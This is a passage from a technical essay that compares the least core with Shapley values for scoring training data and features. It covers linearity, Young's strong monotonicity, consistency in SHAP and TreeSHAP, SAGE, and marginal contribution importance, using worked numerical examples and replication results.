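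The null-player property holds for every allocation in the least core, even without the tie-break. If e = 0, a null player i must get at least 0 and the others must together get at least v(N), so i gets exactly 0. If e > 0, suppose i got a positive amount. Removing i from a coalition that is short by e would leave one that is short by more than e, which is impossible, so every coalition that is short by e must exclude i. Taking a little from i and sharing it among the others would then reduce the largest shortfall, which contradicts e being as small as possible. A similar argument rules out a negative amount.

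*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution* also proves a stronger property called consistency. If a new player adds the same amount c to every coalition, that player scores c and the other players' scores don't change.

### Two routes to the same test set

In the running example, the model gets test point A right if it trains on point 1, and test point B right if it trains on points 1 and 2. For A, training on point 1 alone gives the full value of 1, so the least core contains only (1, 0, 0). For B, every split of 1 between points 1 and 2 is in the core, and the split with the smallest sum of squares is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Both results equal the Shapley scores.

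In the game for the whole test set, point 1 must get at least 1, and points 1 and 2 must get 2 between them. The core therefore runs from (1, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 0), and the egalitarian least core is (1, 1, 0). A developer who follows Yan and Procaccia's advice no longer has to add scores, but adding the scores for A and B anyway gives a different answer, (3/2, 1/2, 0). The scores for the whole test set are equal for points 1 and 2, even though point 1 always adds one more correct answer than point 2 in the same position.

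The tie-break causes the disagreement here, because (3/2, 1/2, 0) is also in the core of the whole-test-set game. The nucleolus is another way to choose one allocation from the least core. It makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on, counting a surplus as a negative shortfall. It gives (1, 0, 0) for A, (1/2, 1/2, 0) for B and (3/2, 1/2, 0) for the whole test set, so in this example its scores for A and B add up to its scores for the whole test set. Yan and Procaccia decided against it because it is too hard to compute. They prove that the number of sampled coalitions needed to approximate it can grow exponentially with the number of players.

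Their advice also requires a test set with clear boundaries. Suppose a model makes predictions for two cases like A and one like B, and its owner divides the credit among the data suppliers at the end of each billing period. If all three cases fall in one period, the egalitarian least core gives (2, 1, 0). If the two A cases fall in one period and the B case in the next, the totals are (2, 0, 0) + (1/2, 1/2, 0) = (5/2, 1/2, 0). The supplier of point 2 gets twice as much when all three cases fall in one period, although the model and its predictions are the same. A linear rule would give each supplier the same total either way.

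### A test point drawn at random

The same thing happens when the test point is uncertain. Suppose the model will face A with probability p and B otherwise. The suppliers can apply the egalitarian least core to the expected game now, or wait until the test point is drawn and apply it to that point's game.

| Probability of A | Scores if they settle now | Expected scores if they wait |
|---|---|---|
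| 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| 1/4 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (5/8, 3/8, 0) |
| 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (3/4, 1/4, 0) |
| 3/4 | (3/4, 1/4, 0) | (7/8, 1/8, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The last column also contains the Shapley scores of the expected game, because the two rules give the same scores for A and for B. Unless the outcome is certain, point 1's supplier does better on average by waiting, and point 2's supplier does better by settling now.

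The middle column does not change until A becomes more likely than B, because up to that point an equal split gives point 1 at least the p it could earn alone. A developer could make A more common in the test set, up to half of all cases, without changing the scores, even though point 1 is sufficient for A and point 2 is useless for it.

Randomness in training has the same effect, because two runs on the same data can produce different models and therefore different games. Under a linear rule, the average of the scores over many runs approaches the score for average performance, but under the egalitarian least core the two can differ no matter how many runs are averaged.

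### Approximate linearity

Yan and Procaccia add in a footnote that the core is linear in an approximate sense. Suppose x leaves no coalition short by more than e₁ in the game v₁, and y leaves none short by more than e₂ in v₂. Then for every coalition S,

x(S) + e₁ ≥ v₁(S) and y(S) + e₂ ≥ v₂(S)

Adding the two inequalities shows that x + y leaves no coalition short by more than e₁ + e₂ in the game v₁ + v₂. The allocation x + y is also efficient, since x(N) + y(N) = v₁(N) + v₂(N). For A and B both shortfalls are zero, so the sum (3/2, 1/2, 0) is in the core of the whole-test-set game.

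The result limits how unstable the added scores can be, but they can still differ from the scores of the combined game. The combined game may also allow a smaller shortfall than e₁ + e₂, as noted in the footnote. For example, suppose two data owners serve two customers. For the first customer, one owner's data is worth 4 alone, the other's is worth 2 alone, and the two together are worth 4. The least core gives (3, 1), with each owner 1 short. For the second customer, the corresponding values are 0, 6 and 8, and the egalitarian least core gives (2, 6) with no shortfall. The sum is (5, 7). In the combined game, the owners can earn 4 and 8 alone and 12 together, so (4, 8) leaves nobody short, while (5, 7) leaves the second owner short by 1. A different tie-break in the combined game wouldn't help, because its least core contains only (4, 8).

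### Convex games

The Shapley value and the egalitarian core can differ even in a convex game, where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. In the running example, point 1 adds 1 to a training set without point 2 and 2 to one with it, point 2 adds 0 without point 1 and 1 with it, and point 3 never adds anything. The whole-test-set game is therefore convex, but its Shapley value is (3/2, 1/2, 0) and its egalitarian core is (1, 1, 0). This contradicts Yan and Procaccia's remark that the two are known to coincide in convex games.

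Acharya and de Raaij correctly state that the core of a convex game is not empty and contains the Shapley value. In such a game, the Shapley value and the least core are both fully stable, so stability is no reason to prefer the least core.

According to Yan and Procaccia, games in supervised learning usually have diminishing returns instead, because each new example or feature adds less when the model already has many. If this holds for every player and every coalition, the amounts the players could earn alone sum to at least v(N), and the core is empty unless the game is additive. For example, if two suppliers have identical datasets and a model trained on either or both has an accuracy of 0.9, the least core gives each supplier 0.45, half of what each could earn alone. In Yan and Procaccia's data-valuation experiments, approximate Shapley values were not close to the approximate least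 core.

### Stability for payments and for explanations

Stability is the main positive argument for the least core. Yan and Procaccia call it crucial if scores are to serve as payments in a data market, where suppliers who could earn more by themselves have a reason to leave. When the core is empty, though, the least core can only limit how much any group loses by staying. What a group can earn alone also depends on the market, since a buyer who already has one of the two identical datasets would pay nothing for the other.

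Payments that give suppliers no reason to break away can still be a poor explanation of how the model uses their data. Suppose a model gets a test point right only if its training data includes example X and at least one of Y and Z, which are near-copies of each other. The Shapley scores are 2/3 for X and 1/6 each for Y and Z. If suppliers are paid by these scores, the suppliers of X and Y together get 5/6, but they could earn 1 without Z, so they have a reason to leave Z out. The only allocation in the core gives 1 to X and nothing to Y or Z, even though the model needs one of them to get the test point right.

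As a prediction about prices this is plausible, because the suppliers of Y and Z would undercut each other. As an explanation it is misleading, because it gives Y and Z no importance although the model fails if both are missing. The same thing happens with any redundant example when the core is not empty. Efficiency turns the minimum for everyone else into a maximum for player i:

xᵢ ≤ v(N) − v(N without i) + e

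With e = 0, no player can get more than its leave-one-out score.

An input feature can't leave a model and earn money elsewhere, so the market argument doesn't apply to feature scores. The constraints can still make sense as a limit on error, because they keep a group's total score from falling more than e below what the group achieves alone. But many different sets of scores may satisfy them. In the house-price example, the floor area raises the prediction by 40 alone, the district by 20, and the two together by 100. The egalitarian least core gives each feature 50, because equal scores already meet both minimums. The Shapley scores are 60 for the area and 40 for the district, because the area adds 20 more than the district whether each is added first or second. Yan and Procaccia concede that neither rule suits non-additive models, and they attribute this to how researchers set up the game.

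Others doubt that stability matters much even for payments. In *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023) repeat Yan and Procaccia's experiments. They accept the original paper's point about linearity but question the one about stability. They note that most data values lie close to zero, and that running the valuation again can reorder many examples. Most suppliers would learn very little from prices based on such values. In *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024) doubt for similar reasons that either least-core or Shapley scores are suitable for data markets.

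### How people divide money

Yan and Procaccia also cite behavioural evidence, which they take to suggest that people see the core as fair. Williams (1988), in *An empirical test of cooperative game solution concepts*, tested several solutions on data from naturally occurring markets, in the largest such test at the time. The results supported the core, and in particular a solution known as "equal propensity to disrupt", with weaker support for the Shapley value and the nucleolus.

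Payments in a market also reflect what each participant can threaten to do, so they are weak evidence about fairness. The nucleolus lies in the core whenever the core is not empty, so its poorer result suggests that the choice of core allocation matters. Evidence for the core in general is therefore not evidence for the egalitarian choice. Laboratory results are less favourable. In *Coalition Formation in a Five-Person Market Game*, 11 groups of five students each played six market games, and none of the four solution concepts tested fully explained the outcomes.

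Experiments with impartial participants are a better test of fairness, because the person who divides the money gains nothing from the division. d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, asked people online to divide 60 pieces of gold among three fictional players of a video game. In one game, the players could earn 30, 20 and 10 alone, and every group earned the sum of its members' amounts, so the core contains only the division (30, 20, 10). An equal split gives the first player 20, which is 10 less than that player could earn alone. In every game of this first experiment, including this one, at least 25 of the 75 participants chose an equal split. Many participants evidently did not consider stability necessary for fairness.

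The evidence on additivity is mixed. The divisions in d'Eon and Larson's experiments violated it, and people gave more weight to what each player could earn alone than the Shapley value does. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) found that a mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value described the choices of impartial observers well. Both are linear, so a mixture with fixed weights is linear too. The players in their experiment earned nothing alone, which may explain why the results differ.

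### Sampling coalitions

Linear scores for nearest-neighbour models can be computed quickly by scoring each test point separately and adding the results. This shortcut can give the wrong answer for the egalitarian least core, whose linear program has a constraint for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions.

Yan and Procaccia instead sample coalitions at random and solve the program with only those constraints. They prove that with a sample of order (n + log(1/Δ))/δ², the resulting allocation has probability at least 1 − Δ of violating at most a fraction δ of all the constraints, measured against the true smallest shortfall. If each coalition is also allowed a small extra shortfall, the required sample grows only with the logarithm of n.

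The guarantee limits how many constraints the scores violate, but not how far they are from the correct scores. Suppose the sample for the whole-test-set game contains every coalition except {1, 2}. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (1, 1/2, 1/2), which violates one constraint in eight. Points 2 and 3 get the same score, even though point 3 is a null player and the correct score for point 2 is 1.

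Solving a large linear program is slow. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* presents algorithms that instead adjust the payoffs step by step. The simplest takes one coalition at a time, divides any shortfall beyond the permitted e equally among its members, and then moves to the nearest efficient allocation without negative payoffs.

### The experiments and their replication

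Yan and Procaccia first tested their sampling method on games small enough to solve exactly. They used three public datasets with 10 to 14 features to predict the party of members of Congress, the diagnosis of breast cancer and the origin of wines. The features were the players, and the value of a coalition was the test accuracy of a logistic regression that used only those features. When they computed the allocation from the constraints for a small fraction of the coalitions, it violated few of the constraints for the full set. The nucleolus did worse in the same kind of test, and most coalitions failed its conditions even with a sizeable sample.

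Yan and Procaccia then compared the least core with Shapley estimates for valuing training data. One dataset had 200 synthetic points with 50 features each, and another had 600 photographs of dogs and fish. Each method had a budget of between 5,000 and 50,000 coalition evaluations. They removed the highest-scored or lowest-scored examples 5% at a time, retrained a logistic regression and recorded its accuracy. If the scores are good, removing the highest-scored examples should lower accuracy quickly, and removing the lowest-scored should raise it. A third dataset contained 1,000 Enron emails with 20% of the labels flipped, and the budget for it was 5,000 evaluations.

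Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado repeated these experiments after obtaining code from Yan and Procaccia. They confirmed the result on sampled constraints, but several of the others changed:

| Task | Original result | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Remove best synthetic points | Least core well ahead | Similar, but leave-one-out did about as well |
| Remove best dog and fish images | Least core slightly ahead | Ahead by an inconclusive 0.5% in accuracy |
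| Remove worst synthetic points | Least core well ahead | No clear winner |
| Add noise to some examples | Clean data's share of the value rises with the noise | Share stays about the same |
| Find flipped Enron labels | Least core much better than random choice | Shapley estimate as good or better |

The original Enron experiment compared the least core only with random choice. The replication added a Shapley estimate from Truncated Monte Carlo, which had a detection rate about 50% higher than that of the least core. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado conclude that the least core is better at finding valuable examples and similar or worse at everything else. They would choose a form of the Shapley value for finding outliers.

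They also found that the original code did not allow negative payoffs, although the published program has no such restriction. This can matter for bad data. In the earlier example with a good training point and a mislabelled one that ruins the model, the least core gives (1/2, −1/2), the same as the Shapley value. Without negative payoffs it gives (0, 0), so the harmful point gets the same score as the good one.

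The fixed budgets make it hard to draw conclusions about the rules themselves. On the synthetic data, Truncated Monte Carlo needed 2.17 million evaluations to converge, over 40 times the largest budget. Yan and Procaccia report 2,200 evaluations for the "exact" least core, although the full program for 200 points has 2²⁰⁰ constraints. Their results show which scores are useful after little computation, but a nonlinear rule might lose its advantage if one could compute both rules exactly.

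*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution* comes closer to comparing the rules, because it computes its linear scores exactly. For single predictions of tree models on 12 datasets, it ranks the features, adds them in that order and scores a ranking higher if the model's output rises early. The egalitarian least core beat the best of ten semivalues, including the Shapley value, on six datasets and lost on the other six.

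Semmler and de Benito Delgado compared the least core with five other methods for valuing training data, on nine datasets. They wanted to give it about 125,000 constraints, to match the budgets of the Shapley methods, but the solvers often failed, so they used 5,000. With 5,000 constraints, the least core did poorly at finding the most valuable examples on several datasets, although it matched the best method on a dataset of speech sounds. The Banzhaf value, which is linear, also used 5,000 evaluations and was the best method overall for this task. It was much worse at finding flipped labels, where Truncated Monte Carlo did well.

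## SHAP: the same scores without assuming linearity

Defining one game for the whole test set removes the need to add scores, but the argument for the Shapley value also assumes linearity. Without that assumption, several scoring rules satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property. Some game theorists have doubted additivity as a premise, including Luce and Raiffa (1957) and later Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), who called it "mathematically convenient".

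One reason to doubt linearity is that a supplier who bargains over two contracts at once can threaten to refuse both, so the result may differ from what two separate negotiations would produce. This matters if scores are payments to data owners, but much less if they explain a model, because features and training examples don't bargain. Even then, convenience is a poor reason to assume linearity, so it is worth asking whether the Shapley value can be derived without it.

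### Strong monotonicity

In 1985 the game theorist Peyton Young replaced linearity and the null-player property with a single condition, strong monotonicity. It compares one player's marginal contributions in two games, v and w, with the same players. If

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) for every coalition S without i,

then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w). A player whose marginal contributions all rise or stay the same can't lose score, whatever happens to the other players. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets this condition. He recommended the result for problems such as dividing costs, where the game changes over time.

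Another argument is about incentives. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that strong monotonicity deters players from underperforming on purpose. If a data supplier spoils some records and so contributes less to every coalition, the supplier can't end up better off.

The theorem also holds with a weaker condition, marginality, which requires a player's score to be the same in two games whenever the player's marginal contributions are the same in both. Marginality is implied by strong monotonicity, because equal contributions satisfy the inequality in strong monotonicity in both directions.

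### The proof

The first step is to derive the null-player property. In the game where every coalition is worth 0, symmetry and efficiency give every player 0. A null player's marginal contributions in any other game are the same as in this one, all 0, so by marginality the null player also gets 0 there.

In the running example, training point 3 scores 0 in the game for test point B because it is null, and points 1 and 2 score 1/2 each because they are interchangeable. In the game for the whole test set, point 2 adds 1 to training sets that contain point 1 and nothing to the others, as in the game for B, so by marginality it scores 1/2 again. Point 3 is still null, so by efficiency point 1 gets the remaining 3/2. These are the Shapley scores, derived without adding the scores for A to those for B.

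Like the proof with linearity, the general proof writes a game as a weighted sum of unanimity games, each with its own set T. It uses induction on the number of terms. With no terms, every player gets 0. Suppose the scores must be Shapley values in all games with fewer than k terms. In a game with k terms, if player i is outside one of the sets T, deleting that term leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged, so i gets the same score as in the shorter game, which is the Shapley value. Any players who belong to every T are interchangeable, so they share the remainder equally, as they do under the Shapley value.

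This proof splits the game into a sum but never assumes that the scores for the parts add up. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, avoids the splitting too. He changes the game in steps until all the players are interchangeable, keeping one player's marginal contributions fixed at each step. In his example, three players earn nothing alone, and the larger coalitions have these values:

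| Game | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Final | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

All three players are interchangeable in the final game, so each gets 1. Player 3 has the same marginal contributions in the intermediate game as in the final one, so it gets 1 there too. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in the intermediate game and split the remaining 3 equally, so each gets 3/2. Player 2 has the same marginal contributions in the original game as in the intermediate one, so it gets 3/2 there too.

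Pintér's method shows that the theorem still holds when its conditions apply only to certain kinds of game, such as convex games or games in which every added player raises the value. Pintér points out that Shapley's original argument, which uses linearity, fails for the second kind. No player in such a game is null, so the null-player property excludes nothing, and dividing v(N) equally among all players is efficient, symmetric and linear. Marginality excludes equal division because each player's share would rise when someone else becomes more productive, even if their own contributions stay the same. Games close to this kind occur in machine learning. A linear regression, for example, almost always fits its training data better with each added feature, as long as there are more cases than features.

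### What the least core gives up

Because the Shapley value is linear, anyone who accepts efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity has to accept linearity too. Young's theorem also implies that any other efficient and symmetric rule violates strong monotonicity in at least one case.

The egalitarian least core does so in the running example. It gives training point 2 a score of 1/2 in the game for B and 1 in the whole-test-set game, although the point's marginal contributions are the same in both. The score doubles because the test set now includes A, for which point 2 is useless. If a buyer paid for data by these scores, point 2's supplier would want the buyer to add test points that point 2 doesn't help with.

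A defender of the least core can reply that it is meant to make shares as equal as stability allows. Adding A raises the total from 1 to 2, and point 1 can produce only 1 on its own, so an equal split becomes stable. On this view marginality is too strict, since under it point 2 gets no share of a gain it didn't help to produce. Many people do share such gains. The equal splits that participants chose in d'Eon and Larson's experiment violate marginality, and so does the mixture of equal split and Shapley value that de Clippel and Rozen found.

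A different choice from the least core would fix the running example, but not every case. In the earlier example with the near-copies Y and Z, the model needs X and at least one of the copies, and the core gives Y nothing. Suppose the model gets another test point right if it trains on Z, or on both X and Y. In both games, adding Y makes a difference only if X is present and Z is absent, so Y's marginal contributions are the same. But in the second game, the least core gives 1/2 to Z and 1/2 to X and Y together. X and Y are interchangeable there, so any symmetric choice gives Y a score of 1/4 instead of 0.

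Young also proved that with five or more players, no rule that always selects from the core when it is not empty can satisfy coalitional monotonicity. This much weaker condition requires only that when one coalition's value rises and all the others stay the same, no member of that coalition loses score. If a rule violates it, a training example could lose score because a training set that includes it now produces a better model.

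These violations are a drawback of the least core for explanations, because a score meant to describe what a training example does for the model shouldn't change if the example's effect stays the same in every training set. The case for strong monotonicity is weaker for payments, because what a supplier can demand depends on what the others could earn without that supplier. A buyer who needs suppliers to stay may reasonably accept some violations in exchange for stability.

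### Consistency in SHAP

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a widely used method for explaining single predictions with Shapley values. Its inventors, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, justify it by Young's theorem. They consider additive feature attributions, a form that six existing methods share, and require three properties:

- Local accuracy, or efficiency: the scores and a baseline φ₀ add up to the prediction.
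- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, its score doesn't fall. This is strong monotonicity, stated for models.

Linearity isn't on the list. Missingness concerns only features that the input lacks, such as a blood test the patient never had, so it requires nothing when the input includes every feature. It can be mistaken for the null-player property, but the two are different. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses "additivity" to mean local accuracy, and so efficiency, rather than linearity.

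Consistency became the main argument for using SHAP on decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) compares SHAP with the Saabas method, the only earlier method for scoring features in an individual prediction from a tree model. The Saabas method follows an input down the tree and credits each change in the expected prediction to the feature used at that split.

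This violates consistency. Suppose a tree predicts a risk of 4 for smokers with high blood pressure and 0 for everyone else, and the four combinations of the two features are equally common, so the average prediction is 1. If the tree splits on smoking first, the expected prediction for a smoker with high blood pressure rises from 1 to 2 at the smoking split and from 2 to 4 at the blood pressure split. Smoking therefore gets a score of 1 and blood pressure gets 2.

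A revised model adds 1 to the risk of everyone with high blood pressure, and its tree splits on blood pressure first. For the same person, the expected prediction goes from 1.5 to 3 after the split on blood pressure, then to 5 after the split on smoking. So blood pressure gets 1.5, less than before, although the model now relies on it more. But its marginal contribution rises from 1 to 1.5 when it comes first and from 2 to 2.5 when it comes after smoking, so its Shapley score rises from 1.5 to 2. The Shapley score for smoking stays at 1.5.

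This is a good reason to reject the Saabas method, and it doesn't depend on adding games together. Consistency is also easier to defend than linearity, because developers revise models all the time and compare the explanations.

### The missing symmetry condition

Young's theorem also needs symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee call redundant in their setting. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that it isn't. The counterexample adds the features in one fixed order and scores each by the change it makes to the model's output. The scores add up to the right total, and missing features get 0. Each score is a single marginal contribution, so it can't fall when all of that feature's marginal contributions rise. But suppose the output is 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either and 3 with both.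 The features are interchangeable, yet the one added first gets 1 and the other gets 2.

So Lundberg and Lee's three properties allow other scores besides Shapley values, including the credits from any fixed order and any fixed average of such credits. Later work still repeats the claim that only Shapley values satisfy the three properties, without adding symmetry, including *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) and the survey by Sarpong and Commey. *Explainable AI for Trees* infers that Saabas scores must violate consistency because they satisfy the other two properties and differ from SHAP scores. This doesn't follow without symmetry, although the smoking example shows that Saabas scores do violate consistency.

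Van Batenburg also finds a mistake in the formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem. Suppose an input has two features and lacks a third, and the output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with only one of them and 2 with both. The formula gives scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which add up to 1 instead of the predicted 2. The standard Shapley formula, which Lundberg and Lee state correctly elsewhere in the paper, gives each of the two features a score of 1.

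To repair the theorem, van Batenburg adds symmetry, but only for features that are present. Without that restriction, symmetry could require a present feature to have the same score as a missing one, which must be 0. He restricts consistency in the same way. He then subtracts the baseline from the model's outputs to get a game among the present features, and shows that efficiency and strong monotonicity in this game correspond to local accuracy and consistency for the model. By Young's theorem, the scores must then be Shapley values.

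The proof also needs a model for every possible game. Van Batenburg takes v(S) to be the model's output at a single modified input, so he can construct a model for any game by choosing its outputs at those inputs. Consistency must therefore hold even for functions that nobody would train, just as linearity had to hold for every game in Shapley's proof. SHAP's usual games average the output over many inputs, so the proof would need a separate argument that models can produce enough different games of this kind.

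### Adding scores over trees

The SHAP software relies on linearity, even though SHAP's justification doesn't assume it. A tree ensemble's prediction is the sum or average of its trees' predictions, so its Shapley scores are the sum or average of the trees' scores.

For example, the revised risk model is the original tree plus a one-split tree that predicts 1 for high blood pressure and 0 otherwise. The original tree's Shapley scores are 1.5 for smoking and 1.5 for blood pressure, and the one-split tree's are 0 and 0.5. Adding the two trees' scores for each feature gives the revised model's scores, 1.5 for smoking and 2 for blood pressure.

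TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for tree ensembles, computes exact scores. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time is proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth, so doubling the number of trees only doubles the running time. This shortcut doesn't work for the egalitarian least core.

Adding the trees' SHAP scores explains only the quantity that the trees sum to. In a boosted classifier, this is usually the log-odds, which a separate formula converts into a probability. The game for the probability is not the sum of the games for the trees, so adding the trees' scores doesn't explain the probability.

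### Prompts and random outputs

In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) score the parts of a prompt to a language model. In their experiments, the value of a coalition of parts is the similarity between the model's response to those parts alone and its response to the full prompt. They never combine games, so linearity has "no operational role" in their work and they leave it out of their list of properties.

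Naudot and colleagues are right about their procedure, but leaving linearity out weakens the case for their scoring rule, because the egalitarian least core also has the three properties remaining on their list. They could replace linearity with strong monotonicity, which would single out the Shapley value without using sums of games.

Linearity is also useful in their setting, though they don't mention this. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same part of a prompt can get a different response each time. The Shapley formula uses the value of most coalitions several times, sometimes adding it and sometimes subtracting it. If the program generates a new response each time it needs a value, these values no longer cancel, and Naudot and colleagues show that the scores may not add up to v(N) − v(∅). They solve this by storing one value for each coalition and reusing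 it.

Without storage, the scores are still right on average because the Shapley formula is linear in the values of v, so a developer can average the scores from repeated runs, as with randomness in training.

### Models with several outputs

Many models predict several things at once. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, use data on 15,931 people to predict age, sex and a metabolic risk score from 75 measurements, mainly blood markers. Users of SHAP normally score the features for each output separately. Biccari and colleagues ask whether a scoring rule could mix the outputs instead, so that a blood marker's score for age would depend partly on how the model uses it to predict sex.

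They let v(S) be a list of numbers, one for each output, and apply the four Shapley properties to whole lists. They prove that only one rule has all four properties, and that it scores each output separately. They write that additivity plays a "particularly structural role" in the proof.

To see why, suppose only the prediction of age depends on the features. A rule could add 1 to one feature's score for sex and subtract 1 from another's without changing the totals. Symmetry excludes this if the two features are interchangeable, and the null-player property excludes it if either feature is null, but otherwise both properties allow it. This example contradicts the claim, in the proof sketch in the paper's main text, that efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property are enough for games with a single varying output. Those three properties are enough for unanimity games, and additivity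 extends the result to all other games.

A user who accepts marginality also has to score each output separately, even without assuming anything about sums of games. This is because the induction behind Young's theorem still works when the weights on the unanimity games are lists of numbers.

Biccari and colleagues stress that their result depends on the properties they chose, and that other properties allow joint scores. One option is to combine the outputs into a single number before scoring. If this number is a weighted sum of the outputs, a doctor can reweight the existing Shapley scores for each output, just as a developer can reweight test points.

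## Feature importance over a whole dataset

SHAP explains one prediction at a time. A bank may instead want to know which features matter across all its loan decisions, and a biologist may want to know which genes matter for a disease in general. They can score the features for every example and combine the scores, or they can define a single game on the whole dataset. Yan and Procaccia advise the second approach for test sets, and statisticians used it long before their paper.

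### R-squared as the value of a coalition

The R² of a regression is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. In 1987 the statistician William Kruskal proposed measuring a predictor's importance by averaging over all the orders in which the predictors can enter the regression. In 2001 Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin connected this to game theory by treating the predictors as players and v(S) as the R² of a regression on the predictors in S.

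Suppose experience alone explains 40% of the variance in salaries, education alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 50%. Experience adds 0.4 to R² if it enters the regression first and 0.2 if it enters second, so its Shapley score is the average, 0.3. Education adds 0.3 if it enters first and 0.1 if it enters second, so its score is 0.2. The two scores add up to 0.5, the R² of the full regression, and computing them doesn't require scores for individual employees.

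R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. That variance is the same for every set of features S, so once the regressions are fitted, R² is an average over cases, unlike F1. By linearity, the scores for the whole dataset are then averages of scores for single employees, though analysts who use R² scores don't need this property.

### SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call the R² method Shapley Net Effects and find it often impractical, because it requires a new regression for every subset of features. Their own method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), keeps one trained model f and uses the game

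v(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)]

Here f_S is the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known, f_∅ is its average prediction, and ℓ is the loss. The value of a coalition, v(S), is how much its features reduce the average loss. If the loss is squared error and f is the best possible model, v(S) is the variance that S explains, so dividing it by the total variance gives an R² that isn't limited to linear regression.

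Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the outcome is y = x₁ + x₂. The model f = x₁ + x₂ predicts it perfectly. Its average prediction is 0, which gives a squared error of 4 when the features agree and 0 when they differ. Each example has its own game, with the reduction in loss on that example as the value:

| Example | One feature known | Both known | Score of each feature |
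|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Features differ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The SAGE scores, in the last row, are the averages of the scores for single examples. This follows from linearity, because the SAGE game is the average of the games for the examples.

Scoring test points separately made an exact calculation practical for nearest-neighbour models, but it wastes computation for SAGE. Covert and colleagues found that calculating SHAP scores on the loss for every example and averaging them took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as their own algorithm. Their algorithm draws a random example and a random order of the features, credits each feature with the change in loss on that example, and averages the credits over many draws. A single draw is a poor estimate of the scores for any one example, but linearity guarantees that the average approaches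 the right score for the dataset.

SAGE is linear over examples but not over models. Take the models 2x₁ and 2x₂, each of which overweights one feature and omits the other. Both have an average squared error of 2, no better than always predicting 0, and all their SAGE scores are 0. Their average is the perfect model x₁ + x₂, whose SAGE scores are 1 and 1. SHAP scores for predictions do average here. The two models' scores are (2x₁, 0) and (0, 2x₂), and the averaged model's are (x₁, x₂). The Shapley value is linear in both cases, but the loss is not a linear function of the prediction, so the averaged model's SAGE game is not the average of the two models' games.

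Covert and colleagues also tested whether the total score of a subset of features indicates how well a model performs when retrained on that subset. The correlation was 0.99 on a bank marketing dataset but only 0.49 on images of handwritten digits. Scoring each feature by how well it predicts alone did about as well, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.49. On this test, averaging over coalitions was little better than a much simpler linear score.

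### Mean absolute SHAP values

Many SHAP users measure a feature's importance over a dataset by averaging the absolute values of its scores. Suppose the model is f(x) = x and the dataset consists of x = 1 and x = −1. The average prediction is 0, so the SHAP scores are 1 and −1. Their average is 0, and their mean absolute value is 1.

The plain average shows whether the feature raises or lowers predictions on balance, but this is usually uninformative over the data that define the baseline. If missing features are averaged out given the known ones, then for every set S of known features, the expected prediction given S averages over the dataset to the model's average prediction. Every feature is therefore a null player in the averaged game and scores 0, whatever the model. Defining one game on the whole dataset is useful only if v measures something that doesn't cancel out, such as performance.

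The mean absolute value instead measures how far the feature typically moves a prediction in either direction. Computing it requires the scores for single examples, because it can't be recovered from the averaged game. This summary is nonlinear over models as well as examples. The models x and −x each have a mean absolute score of 1, but their sum always predicts 0, so its score is 0. People who use this summary give up linearity at the last step, even though they chose Shapley values for the earlier steps.

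Neither summary shows whether the feature helps the model predict the outcome. If the outcome is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of x, then x still has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1 in the model f(x) = x. The model's mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 for always predicting 0, so x has a SAGE score of −1. In a more realistic case, Covert and colleagues shifted the month in the bank's test data by one. The month's SAGE score fell well below its value on correctly coded data, which would alert a developer to the error.

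### The largest marginal contribution

A biologist who suspects that a biochemical pathway causes a disease may measure many proteins from it. The measurements will be correlated, and the Shapley value divides the credit among them, so each may end up looking unimportant. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, propose a score for this situation, MCI, which is the feature's largest marginal contribution to any coalition:

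MCI_i(v) = max over S of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The score is meant to explain the data rather than one trained model. The value v(S) is therefore the performance of the best model that uses only the features in S, and it can't fall when S grows. Catav and colleagues derive MCI from three axioms:

- Marginal contribution: a feature's score is at least v(N) − v(N without i), its leave-one-out score.
- Elimination: removing other features from the dataset can't raise a feature's score.
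- Minimalism: the scores are the smallest that satisfy the other two axioms.

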